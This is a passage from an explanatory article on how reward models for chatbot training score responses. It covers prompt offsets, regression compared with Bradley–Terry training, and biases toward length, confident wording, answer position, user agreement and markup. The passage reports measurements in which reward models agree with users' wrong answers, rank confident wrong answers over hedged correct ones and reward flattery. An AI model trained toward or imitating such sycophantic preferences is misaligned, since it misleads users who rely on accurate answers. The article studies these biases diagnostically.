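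Multiplying the scores does change the split. Doubling both, to 2.4 and 0.4, makes it 88% to 12%, the same as halving $\beta$. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

Filtering a whole dataset is where the offset does matter. Imagine a developer who has two answers to a request for a soup recipe and two to a request for a cover letter, and who wants to keep the better half of the four. Here are the scores from three reward models that differ only in the offset for the cover letter:

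| | No offset | Offset of 2 | Offset of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe, better answer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recipe, worse answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Letter, better answer | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Letter, worse answer | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| The developer keeps | both recipes | the better answer to each | both letters |

All three models have the same training loss and ranking accuracy, so a benchmark built from preference pairs couldn't distinguish them. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping everything above 2.2, has the same problem. Comparing two chatbots by their average scores is safe only if both answer the same prompts, because then the offsets cancel.

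### Do real offsets carry information?

The loss doesn't constrain the offset, but a trained network still has one for every prompt. The offset could be noise, or it could reflect something real, such as chatbots answering some prompts better than others.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first measured the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. This share is 1 if all responses to the same prompt get the same score, and about 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, their six main reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. The human ratings of the same responses had a share of −0.01, which is zero within the margin of error. The reward models scored responses to some prompts consistently higher than responses to others, which the human raters did not do.

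Part of the score clearly reflects something other than quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts by length, every released reward model scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings hardly differed between the two halves.

Much of the clustering persisted when every prompt was replaced with the same generic instruction, so the responses to one prompt must have something in common, perhaps their topic, that moves their scores together. Response length explained little of the clustering.

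Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested removing the offset before filtering on the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts (a share of 0.26). They used 378 prompts with four responses each, and each response had one annotator's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. The task was to keep the best 30% (454 responses). Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gave 3.73. Selecting by raw score gave between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model.

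Each prompt's offset was estimated as the average score of twelve other responses to it, written by two small language models. Subtracting this offset doesn't change the order of the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n and ranking accuracy stay exactly the same. The selected responses nevertheless got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest loss. Subtracting the averages replaced half of its selected responses. The responses removed had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the average for the whole selection fell by 0.33. After subtraction, a high score means that a response is better than a typical answer to the same prompt, but the response may still not be good. For every model, the selection shifted from prompts with good answers towards prompts with poor ones.

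The result held up in several variations:

- When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used separate prompts to choose how much of the average to subtract, the best amount was zero for nearly every model.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which grade by writing a digit, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.
- On news summaries, five of the six reward models did worse after subtraction, though the drop was clear for only four.
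- On IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions, all six did worse.

IFEval shows why the level of the score is useful. For 272 of its 541 prompts, the six candidate responses either all passed the strict check or all failed it. Ranking the responses to any one of those prompts makes no difference, so a filter can gain there only by picking the right prompts.

The size of the loss depended on which model wrote the extra responses, so these experiments don't isolate a pure offset. They do show that raw scores contain useful information about which prompts have good answers, even though Bradley–Terry training doesn't require it. Most of the remaining room for improvement is also in comparing prompts. On HelpSteer, an ideal division of the 454 places among prompts would have improved the six models' results by 0.36 to 0.48 points, without changing the order within any prompt.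 Correcting that order as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06.

### Training the level on purpose

Regression supplies the information that comparisons lack, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters by splitting its loss in two. Suppose a prompt has several responses with scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, and the errors are $e_j = r_j - h_j$. The average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

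where a bar marks an average over the prompt's responses. The first term on the right concerns only the differences between responses. The other is the squared distance between the prompt's average score and its average rating. If two responses have ratings of 3 and 1 and scores of 4 and 1, each term is 0.25.

They trained three versions of the same model. One used the whole loss. One used average ratings that they had shuffled among the prompts, so that each prompt had the wrong target. One left out the term for the average, and so, like a Bradley–Terry model, learned only differences. Everything else was the same, including the 5,239 training prompts. They repeated each version with five random seeds at two model sizes, then tested on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping the top 30%:

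| Parameters | Target for the prompt's average | Ranking accuracy | Average rating of kept responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| 1.7 billion | none | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6 billion | none | 74.2% | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the version with no target for the average ranked pairs best but selected worse responses than the version with correct targets, so choosing a model by ranking accuracy would have led to worse selections. The advantage of correct targets was about 0.12 points at the larger size and 0.10 at the smaller, and it appeared with every seed. Random selection gives 2.85, so at the larger size the correct targets increased the gain over chance by nearly a third.

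A separate experiment trained an actual Bradley–Terry model on the 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. With 1.7 billion parameters, it ranked 66.8% of HelpSteer pairs correctly, compared with 68.1% for the regression model, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models were also about equally good at choosing the best of four responses. But when the models filtered across prompts, the regression model's selection was better by 0.18 points.

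It is unclear whether better selection leads to a better chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a small language model twice, once on data filtered by raw scores and once on data filtered by scores with the offset subtracted. The two filtered sets were quite different, but neither fine-tuned model was detectably better than the other. Neither clearly improved on the original model, so the test had little chance of finding a difference.

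Filtering by raw score discards most of the answers to prompts that chatbots handle badly, and a model may need training most on those prompts. A developer who wants to cover every topic can instead keep the best answer to each prompt, so that score offsets between prompts have no effect.

### Reading one score

Suppose we know only that a reward model gave an answer a score of 2. If the model learned from ratings on a 0 to 4 scale, it predicts that raters would put the answer in the middle. For the best Bradley–Terry model of Wang and colleagues, 2 is close to the highest score it gave any RewardBench response, but another answer to the same prompt might still have scored 2.5.

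Knowing the model's usual scores helps a little. On HelpSteer, the average score for a prompt correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating, so a high score is weak evidence of a good answer. But a threshold from one dataset may not work on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2.

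The difference between two scores for the same prompt is much more informative than one score alone, because the offset cancels. The format gap is one such difference. If a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model had produced the gap of 0.6 in the invented triangle example, it would predict that 65% of people prefer the bulleted version. The bulleted wrong answer scored 0.3 higher than the plain correct one, so the model would also predict that 57% prefer the wrong answer.

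Format gaps can't be compared directly between models. A gap of 0.6 is sizeable on a scale from 0 to 4 but tiny on one from −33.5 to 2.65. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores makes the comparison fairer, but the standard deviation includes variation between prompts, which doesn't affect which of two answers to the same prompt wins.

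## What do reward models learn to prefer besides quality?

A reward model can learn to rely on spurious features, which are properties that predict the labels in the training data without making a response better. For example, a model that ranked answers by counting bullet points would be relying on a spurious feature. Length and confident wording can also become spurious features if the chosen responses tend to be longer or more confident than the rejected ones.

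### How a spurious feature enters the score

Suppose the longer response won 60% of the training pairs, and a reward model's only input was which response was longer. Bradley–Terry training would train the model to score the longer response $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, higher. Ten times as many pairs from the same source wouldn't change this gap, because the longer response would still win about 60% of them.

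A real reward model also uses the content of the text. If it could measure quality perfectly, and labellers cared about nothing else, length would add nothing. But quality is hard to judge and length is easy to detect, so length usually keeps some weight as a hint of quality.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this for a simplified model, in which the difference between two scores is a weighted sum:

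$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = w_c \, \Delta_c + w_s \, \Delta_s$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the difference between the responses in features that matter, such as correctness, and $\Delta_s$ is the difference in spurious features. Training sets the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, and it can make $w_s$ nonzero even if the labellers' choices depend only on $\Delta_c$. This can happen because the chosen and rejected responses differ on average in the spurious feature, as in the example with 60%, or because the spurious feature correlates with a relevant one. If longer answers also tend to contain more correct facts, training attributes some of the facts' effect on the labellers' choices to length.

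*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) points out that both reasons depend on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight. Its proofs are for language models of a very simple form trained with DPO. DPO uses the same kind of loss as Bradley–Terry training, so reward models should behave similarly, though a neural network has no explicit list of features to inspect.

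Spurious features can get into a dataset by accident. For example, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a set of 1,000 pairs that served as a control in experiments on harmful training data. The chosen responses averaged 139 tokens and the rejected ones 107. The chosen responses also had more hedging words (6.1 against 4.4), and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. The reward model trained on these pairs still preferred about 9.5% of the harmful answers in a later test, possibly because those answers happened to contain more hedging.

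Benchmarks have the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) used a program to search RewardBench 2 for surface properties that predict its labels. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label without exception, and the odds of that label were 161 times higher with the apology. In the questions with several equally good answers, length still doubled the odds of one label. In the questions about staying on topic, length and markup were among the best predictors of a rejected response.

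None of the program's 95 candidate properties held up on the questions about precise instruction following. Reward models score lowest on those questions, possibly because shortcuts help them on the others, though following exact instructions may also just be hard.

### Early reports of length bias

By 2023, several groups had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after RLHF, and had mostly blamed the learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the effect to the reward models. They trained one on each of three public datasets, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. For each, they checked how often the longer response had won in the data, and how strongly the finished model's scores correlated with length across eight responses to the same prompt:

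| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Longer response won | Reward model's ranking accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | human labellers | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | votes on a question-and-answer site | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | a language model prompted to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer matches the preference label 55.7% of the time, and the reward model's accuracy was less than six percentage points higher. The model's scores correlated strongly with length, even though the labels favoured longer answers only slightly.

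To find out why reward models favour longer responses, Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the scores of the two responses in every training pair at each epoch. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. When a model was confident and correct, the labeller had usually chosen the longer response. When it was confident and wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. So a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response was the right choice, seems to have had an outsized effect on the scores.

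Balancing the data by length had mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost, at every size of length difference. The correlation between length and score fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but the WebGPT model then ranked only 52.6% of pairs correctly. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the score stops depending on length.

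A score can also depend on length when no preference pairs are used. Some developers have a judge check each answer against a written list of criteria. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which criteria about whether something is present in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight. A longer answer meets more of these criteria, and the policies trained on such checklists wrote longer answers.

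### The reversal in newer models

Developers have since chosen training data to try to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for any remaining length preference and for several other biases. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were trained by the same procedure from different starting models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, built on a small network called DeBERTa.

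The length test uses grade-school maths problems, because a correct solution can be long or short and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, which brought it to 477 words on average. Each reward model had to rank the wrong solution against the concise correct one and against the verbose correct one:

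| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats the wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% |

If length didn't matter, the two columns would be equal. The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they are about equally long, and its 83.7% on verbose solutions comes from their length. The four newer models favor shorter solutions instead. With the Allen Institute's model, padding a correct solution makes it lose to a wrong one almost half the time.

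Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to efforts to remove length bias. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Some of the drop may also be deserved, since a small language model may introduce mistakes or confusing steps when it triples the length of its own solution.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports evidence of a reversal, in which ordinary reward models scored longer correct maths answers markedly lower than shorter ones. The scores were averaged over answers of similar length. These answers were to different problems, though, and harder problems need longer solutions, so part of the difference may come from the problems.

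Outside maths, the reversal mostly disappears. Fein and colleagues computed the rank correlation between score and length for the responses in RewardBench 2. It was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer ones, so all five still tended to score longer responses higher. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they include the prompt offsets. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and among 64 responses to the same open-ended prompt the correlations were weaker, from 0.07 to 0.17 for four models and −0.06 for the Allen Institute's.

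The newer models give a lower score to a solution padded to nearly three times its size, as many readers would. They don't penalise length in itself, since their scores for 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths problem had almost no correlation with length (−0.02 to 0.03). The padding penalty becomes an error when a padded correct solution scores below a wrong one.

### Hedged answers and answer position

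Fein and colleagues also tested how the models treat doubt. They took questions with known answers from four collections, covering maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles, and wrote each answer in two ways. One version states the answer directly, and the other begins with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for the hedged version. A sensible reward model that knows the subject should produce this order:

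$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, since a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. None of the models scored answers this way consistently. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and it scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one 0.7% of the time.

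Most of the models preferred direct wording almost regardless of whether the answer was right, so the preference isn't harmless. On the academic questions, the Llama-based Skywork model gave the direct wording of the correct answer the higher score 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer above the wrong one, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked it below.

The Allen Institute's model did much better in one case, the general-knowledge questions. It scored the direct wording higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. It also scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones in 62.6% of cases, so a reward model can evidently learn to score hedges sensibly.

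In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A model should prefer high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and low confidence when it can't. The correlation between preferred confidence and the ability to identify the correct answer was 0.35 for the best model and zero for the DeBERTa model.

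Reward models can also prefer an answer because of its position among the options, which has nothing to do with quality. Tests of this list four options in the prompt and move the correct one between first, second, third and last place. The question and options stay the same, so accuracy should too. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was between 2 and 28 points in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and below 2 in the other two. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the DeBERTa model did better if the correct option came last, by 37 points on maths questions. The newer models tended to do better if it came first. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the gap was 24 points on maths questions and zero on reasoning puzzles, so testing on a single question set can easily miss this bias.

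### Agreement with the user

Another test adds a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, meaning that it gave the correct option the highest score. They then measured how often the model switched to a user's wrong answer, and how often it agreed when the user's answer was right:

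| Reward model | Agrees with the user's wrong answer | Agrees with the user's right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 43% | 84% |

Ideally, a reward model would never go along with a user who is wrong (0%) and always go along with one who is right (100%). The DeBERTa model went along with the user about equally often in both cases. The Allen Institute's model almost always agreed with a user who was right, but it also gave up a correct answer more than half the time when the user was wrong.

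Some agreement with users is useful. When the reward model had been wrong and the user was right, the Allen Institute's model accepted the user's correction in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the question set, while the Llama-based Skywork model did so in 27% to 50%. Reward models that learn more from users who are right also seem to defer more to users who are wrong. This may be why the simple adjustment that Fein and colleagues devised for length and hedging didn't work well for agreement.

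### The style of particular language models

Language models wrote much of the text in preference data, so a reward model could learn to recognise their writing style. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They calculated the probability of each response under each language model and compared it with the median for the other nine. A high value relative to that median means that the response is unusually typical of that one model. They then correlated this relative value with the reward model's score.

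The average correlation, ignoring sign, was weak for all five reward models, at 0.08 to 0.12. Some individual correlations were stronger. The smallest Skywork model's scores correlated at 0.37 with similarity to Qwen2.5-7B, and the Llama-based Skywork model's scores correlated at −0.21 with similarity to the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models.

All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, so a preference for a reward model's own family can't fully explain the effect. Fein and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to favor familiar phrasing from their training data. But Qwen2.5-7B may also write better answers than the older models on the list, in which case part of the correlation reflects quality. The test can't separate these explanations because it doesn't hold the content fixed.

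### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The tests above check for biases that someone had already thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open-ended test, in which ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, computer code and emojis. All ten models ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard for their size.

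Two reward models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. The top answers for the one built on Gemma were "LOVE" and other spellings of "love", along with "felicity", and "sonder", a word a writer invented in 2012, also ranked near the top. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked high. The lowest-scoring answers for the Gemma-based model included words for violence, slurs and profanity, while those for the Llama-based model were mostly fragments of program code. Words for minority groups were also among the lowest-scoring answers for both.

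Changing the question changed how finely the models distinguished words. Christian and colleagues used two expert-made lists that rate how positive or negative each word is. When the question asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models separated very good words from mildly good ones more sharply than they separated bad words from one another. When it asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher and, on average, were separated more sharply, though only five models showed this clearly.

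Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well for both the best and the worst thing, so the two rankings weren't simply the reverse of each other. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers from terrible ones. That would matter for filtering harmful text, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation because it doesn't vary what the labellers were asked.

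Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Common words are also more positive on average, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for the words' emotional value. The number of models with a clear effect of word frequency fell from ten to two for the "best" question but rose from seven to eight for the "worst" question. The preference for common words therefore depends on the question.

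They also compared the models with people, using a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 visitors. The reward models scored more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a similar question. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model and the visitors was 0.29, so the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

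We shouldn't expect a close match, because the visitors aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Some of the differences are still odd. The visitors ranked the universe first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. The top-ranked item was "Sports bra" for one model and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM, the model with several outputs described earlier.

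The most troubling difference is that "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors and 6,591st among the models. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training is responsible, because names of minority groups appear mostly in offensive responses, which labellers reject. If so, the group's name is a spurious feature of the kind described above, because it predicts rejection without making an answer worse.

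### Which of these preferences are mistakes?

A reward model is clearly wrong to penalise the name of a group or the position of an option. A preference for length is harder to judge because, as Singhal and colleagues note, a longer answer may be more informative. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) proposes counting a preference for the longer response as length bias only when its content is no better.

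To apply the rule to a pair, they use software to lengthen or shorten the responses by adding or removing filler and repetition, and a classifier to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If the reward model reverses its ranking in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, they label the pair as biased. It is hard to decide what counts as the same content, because a step that an expert finds redundant may be one that a beginner needs.

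Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that tested two ways of removing length bias, balancing the data and giving length a separate output. Both weakened the link between score and length, but they also lowered ranking accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. So at least part of the preference for length reflected what people wanted.

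Reward models can also learn to prefer confident wording. When an answer is correct, adding "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't help the reader much. But a labeller who can't check the answer may well choose the confident one, whether or not it's right. The reward model then accurately reproduces these choices, including ones the labellers would have made differently had they known more.

Labellers' preference for agreement conflicts with what developers want. Lamparth and colleagues point to earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people prefer, so favouring agreement helps a reward model predict human choices. Instructions to the judge don't necessarily solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between responses according to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly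 discourage flattery. A reward model with readable weights, fitted to Gemma's choices, still gave flattery a positive weight. The preference labels alone would not have revealed this, because they record which response won but not why.

To test whether a preference came from the labellers, researchers can train two reward models on the same data from different starting models. If their preferences differ, the labels can't fully explain the preference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to follow up on "love" and "freedom". They used 54 variations of the question about the greatest or worst thing, along with lists of words about personal achievement, such as "success", and relationships, such as "friends".

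For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. The original Llama and Gemma models already showed it before any preference training.

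Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, but the choice between them came partly from the starting model rather than from the people whose preferences the score is meant to represent. Comparing Llama-based and Gemma-based models can't show where their shared preferences come from. If both favoured confident wording, for example, that preference could come from the labellers or from habits the two starting models have in common.

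## How much do lists, bold text and other markup change the score?

Researchers can measure a reward model's preference for markup by its format gap, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, write for a prompt $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y_{\text{md}}) - r(x, y_{\text{plain}})$$

Here $y_{\text{md}}$ is an answer in Markdown, the notation with asterisks and hyphens from the triangle example, and $y_{\text{plain}}$ is the same text without the markup.

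To get such pairs, they had a language model write answers in Markdown and then delete the markup without changing a word. Software rejected plain versions with leftover markup, and the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand. One of their pairs, shortened and slightly reworded, looks like this:

```
Here are some tips:

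## Planning Tips

- **Pick a date** that suits most guests.
- **Send invitations early**.
```

```
Here are some tips:

Pick a date that suits most guests.
Send invitations early.
```

The plain version keeps the line breaks, so a reader can still see where each tip starts. But it drops the words "Planning Tips", although the instructions were to keep all the wording. Even carefully made pairs may differ a little in content, so a very small gap in score isn't good evidence of a preference for markup.

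*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The scores come from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a close relative of the URM model described earlier.

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct: the cat illustrates superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the "entanglement" sentence plus a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

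Replacing the right term with a wrong one lowered the score by 0.01, and adding the closing phrase raised it by 0.19, so the longer wrong answer scored 0.18 higher than the correct one. The phrase adds length rather than markup, but markup would also put a wrong answer ahead if it raised the score by more than the error lowered it. Liu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

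Researchers usually measure the effect of markup with a win rate, the share of matched pairs in which the version with the markup scores higher. Ties count as half a win.

### What people and GPT-4 choose

Reward models learn from human choices and from the choices of other language models, so a preference for markup could come from either. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for seven patterns in the winning and losing answers of large preference datasets: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are". One dataset holds about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. Another holds about 170,000 verdicts by GPT-4, the judge in AlpacaEval.

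In the human votes, 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones contained bold text, so 63% of the answers with bold text won. The table gives this share for every pattern, calculated the same way from the published percentages. A pattern unrelated to winning would have a share of 50%.

| Pattern | Share that won, human votes | Share that won, GPT-4 verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 63% | 72% |
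| List | 55% | 55% |
| Emoji | 54% | 59% |
| Exclamation mark | 54% | 52% |
| Link | 53% | 54% |
| Affirmative opening | 53% | 53% |

If both answers in a pair contain a pattern, one of them wins and one loses, which pulls the share of wins towards 50%. This affects lists most, because they appear in about a third of the human-rated answers and in more than half of the AlpacaEval ones. The real preference for lists is probably above 55%.

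Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people, and that people don't share its liking for emojis and links. The figures clearly support the first conclusion for bold text, but show the opposite for exclamation marks. Human voters also chose answers with emojis or links slightly more than half the time, though few answers contained either.

These numbers can't show that people like markup for its own sake, because the two answers in each pair usually come from different chatbots. If the better chatbots also use more bold text, answers with more bold text will win more often even if no voter notices the bold.

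### Removing one pattern at a time

To isolate the effect of format on automatic judges, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, had seven open language models answer them, and selected answers that contained a given pattern. They then removed the pattern and left the rest of the answer as it was. This gave 200 pairs per pattern, which they put to GPT-4 Turbo and six open models. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, in percent:

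| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise model (compares two answers) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX (ordinary reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
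| ArmoRM (several outputs) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX, trained further) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr (DPO) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

ArmoRM has no detectable preference about lists or emojis, because its rates for both are within about seven points of 50%, which could be chance with 200 pairs. But it chose the bold version in 98% of pairs, and three other open models did so at least 95% of the time. Skywork-Critic almost always chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX chose it only 15% of the time.

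The columns for bold text, lists and emojis come closest to measuring the effect of format alone. Removing a link can also remove information a reader would want, and removing "Sure, here are" also changes the wording.

A weak preference can produce a win rate near 100%. FsfairX was trained on about 700,000 pairs in which 2.4% of the winning answers and 1.7% of the losing ones contained bold text, so 58% of the answers with bold text won. A reward model that learned exactly this would add $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.3, to the score of any answer with bold text. The answers in a matched pair differ only in the bold text, so the bold version would win nearly every time. Win rates therefore show how consistent a preference is, but not whether it is large enough to outweigh a difference in content.

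The emoji result for FsfairX also fits its training data, where emojis were slightly more common in losing answers. But models don't always learn such skews. In Zephyr's training data, 34.5% of the winning answers and 27.9% of the losing ones contained lists, yet Zephyr showed no preference for or against lists.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two cases in which formatting changed GPT-4's verdict. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 chose the one with more rigorous notation. After the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 chose that one instead. This may not be a mistake, since both answers were right and the bold one may be easier to follow. A better test would compare a wrong answer that has markup with a correct one that doesn't.

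Zhang and colleagues found that at most 1.4% of the pairs in any part of RewardBench compare an answer that has bold text with one that has none. Differences in lists were more common, but mainly in the safety questions, where only the rejected answer had a list in 8.4% of pairs. A reward model can therefore do very well on RewardBench while giving almost any answer a bonus for bold text. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench but only 67.7 on RM-Bench.

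### How RM-Bench sets format against correctness

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench with more than 1,300 prompts on chat, maths, code and safety. For most prompts, the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both a right answer and a wrong one, so a reward model can't tell them apart by their author's style. In maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt repeatedly, and they kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. The safety questions pair a helpful answer with a needless refusal, or a refusal with a harmful answer from another language model.

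They then made three versions of every answer. GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, so the original was the Markdown version. GPT-4o removed the markup to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. With three right and three wrong answers per prompt, there are nine possible comparisons:

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
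| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed, plain | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy comparisons and less elaborate in the hard ones. The accuracy on each split is the average of its three cells. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on content should score well on all three splits, while one that relies on length or markup will do well on the easy split and badly on the hard one.

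A simplified calculation shows why. Let $c$ be the amount by which the right answer outscores the wrong one when both have the same style, and let $f$ be the bonus for the more elaborate style. If the two simply add up, the right answer wins under these conditions:

$$\text{easy: } c > -f \qquad \text{normal: } c > 0 \qquad \text{hard: } c > f$$

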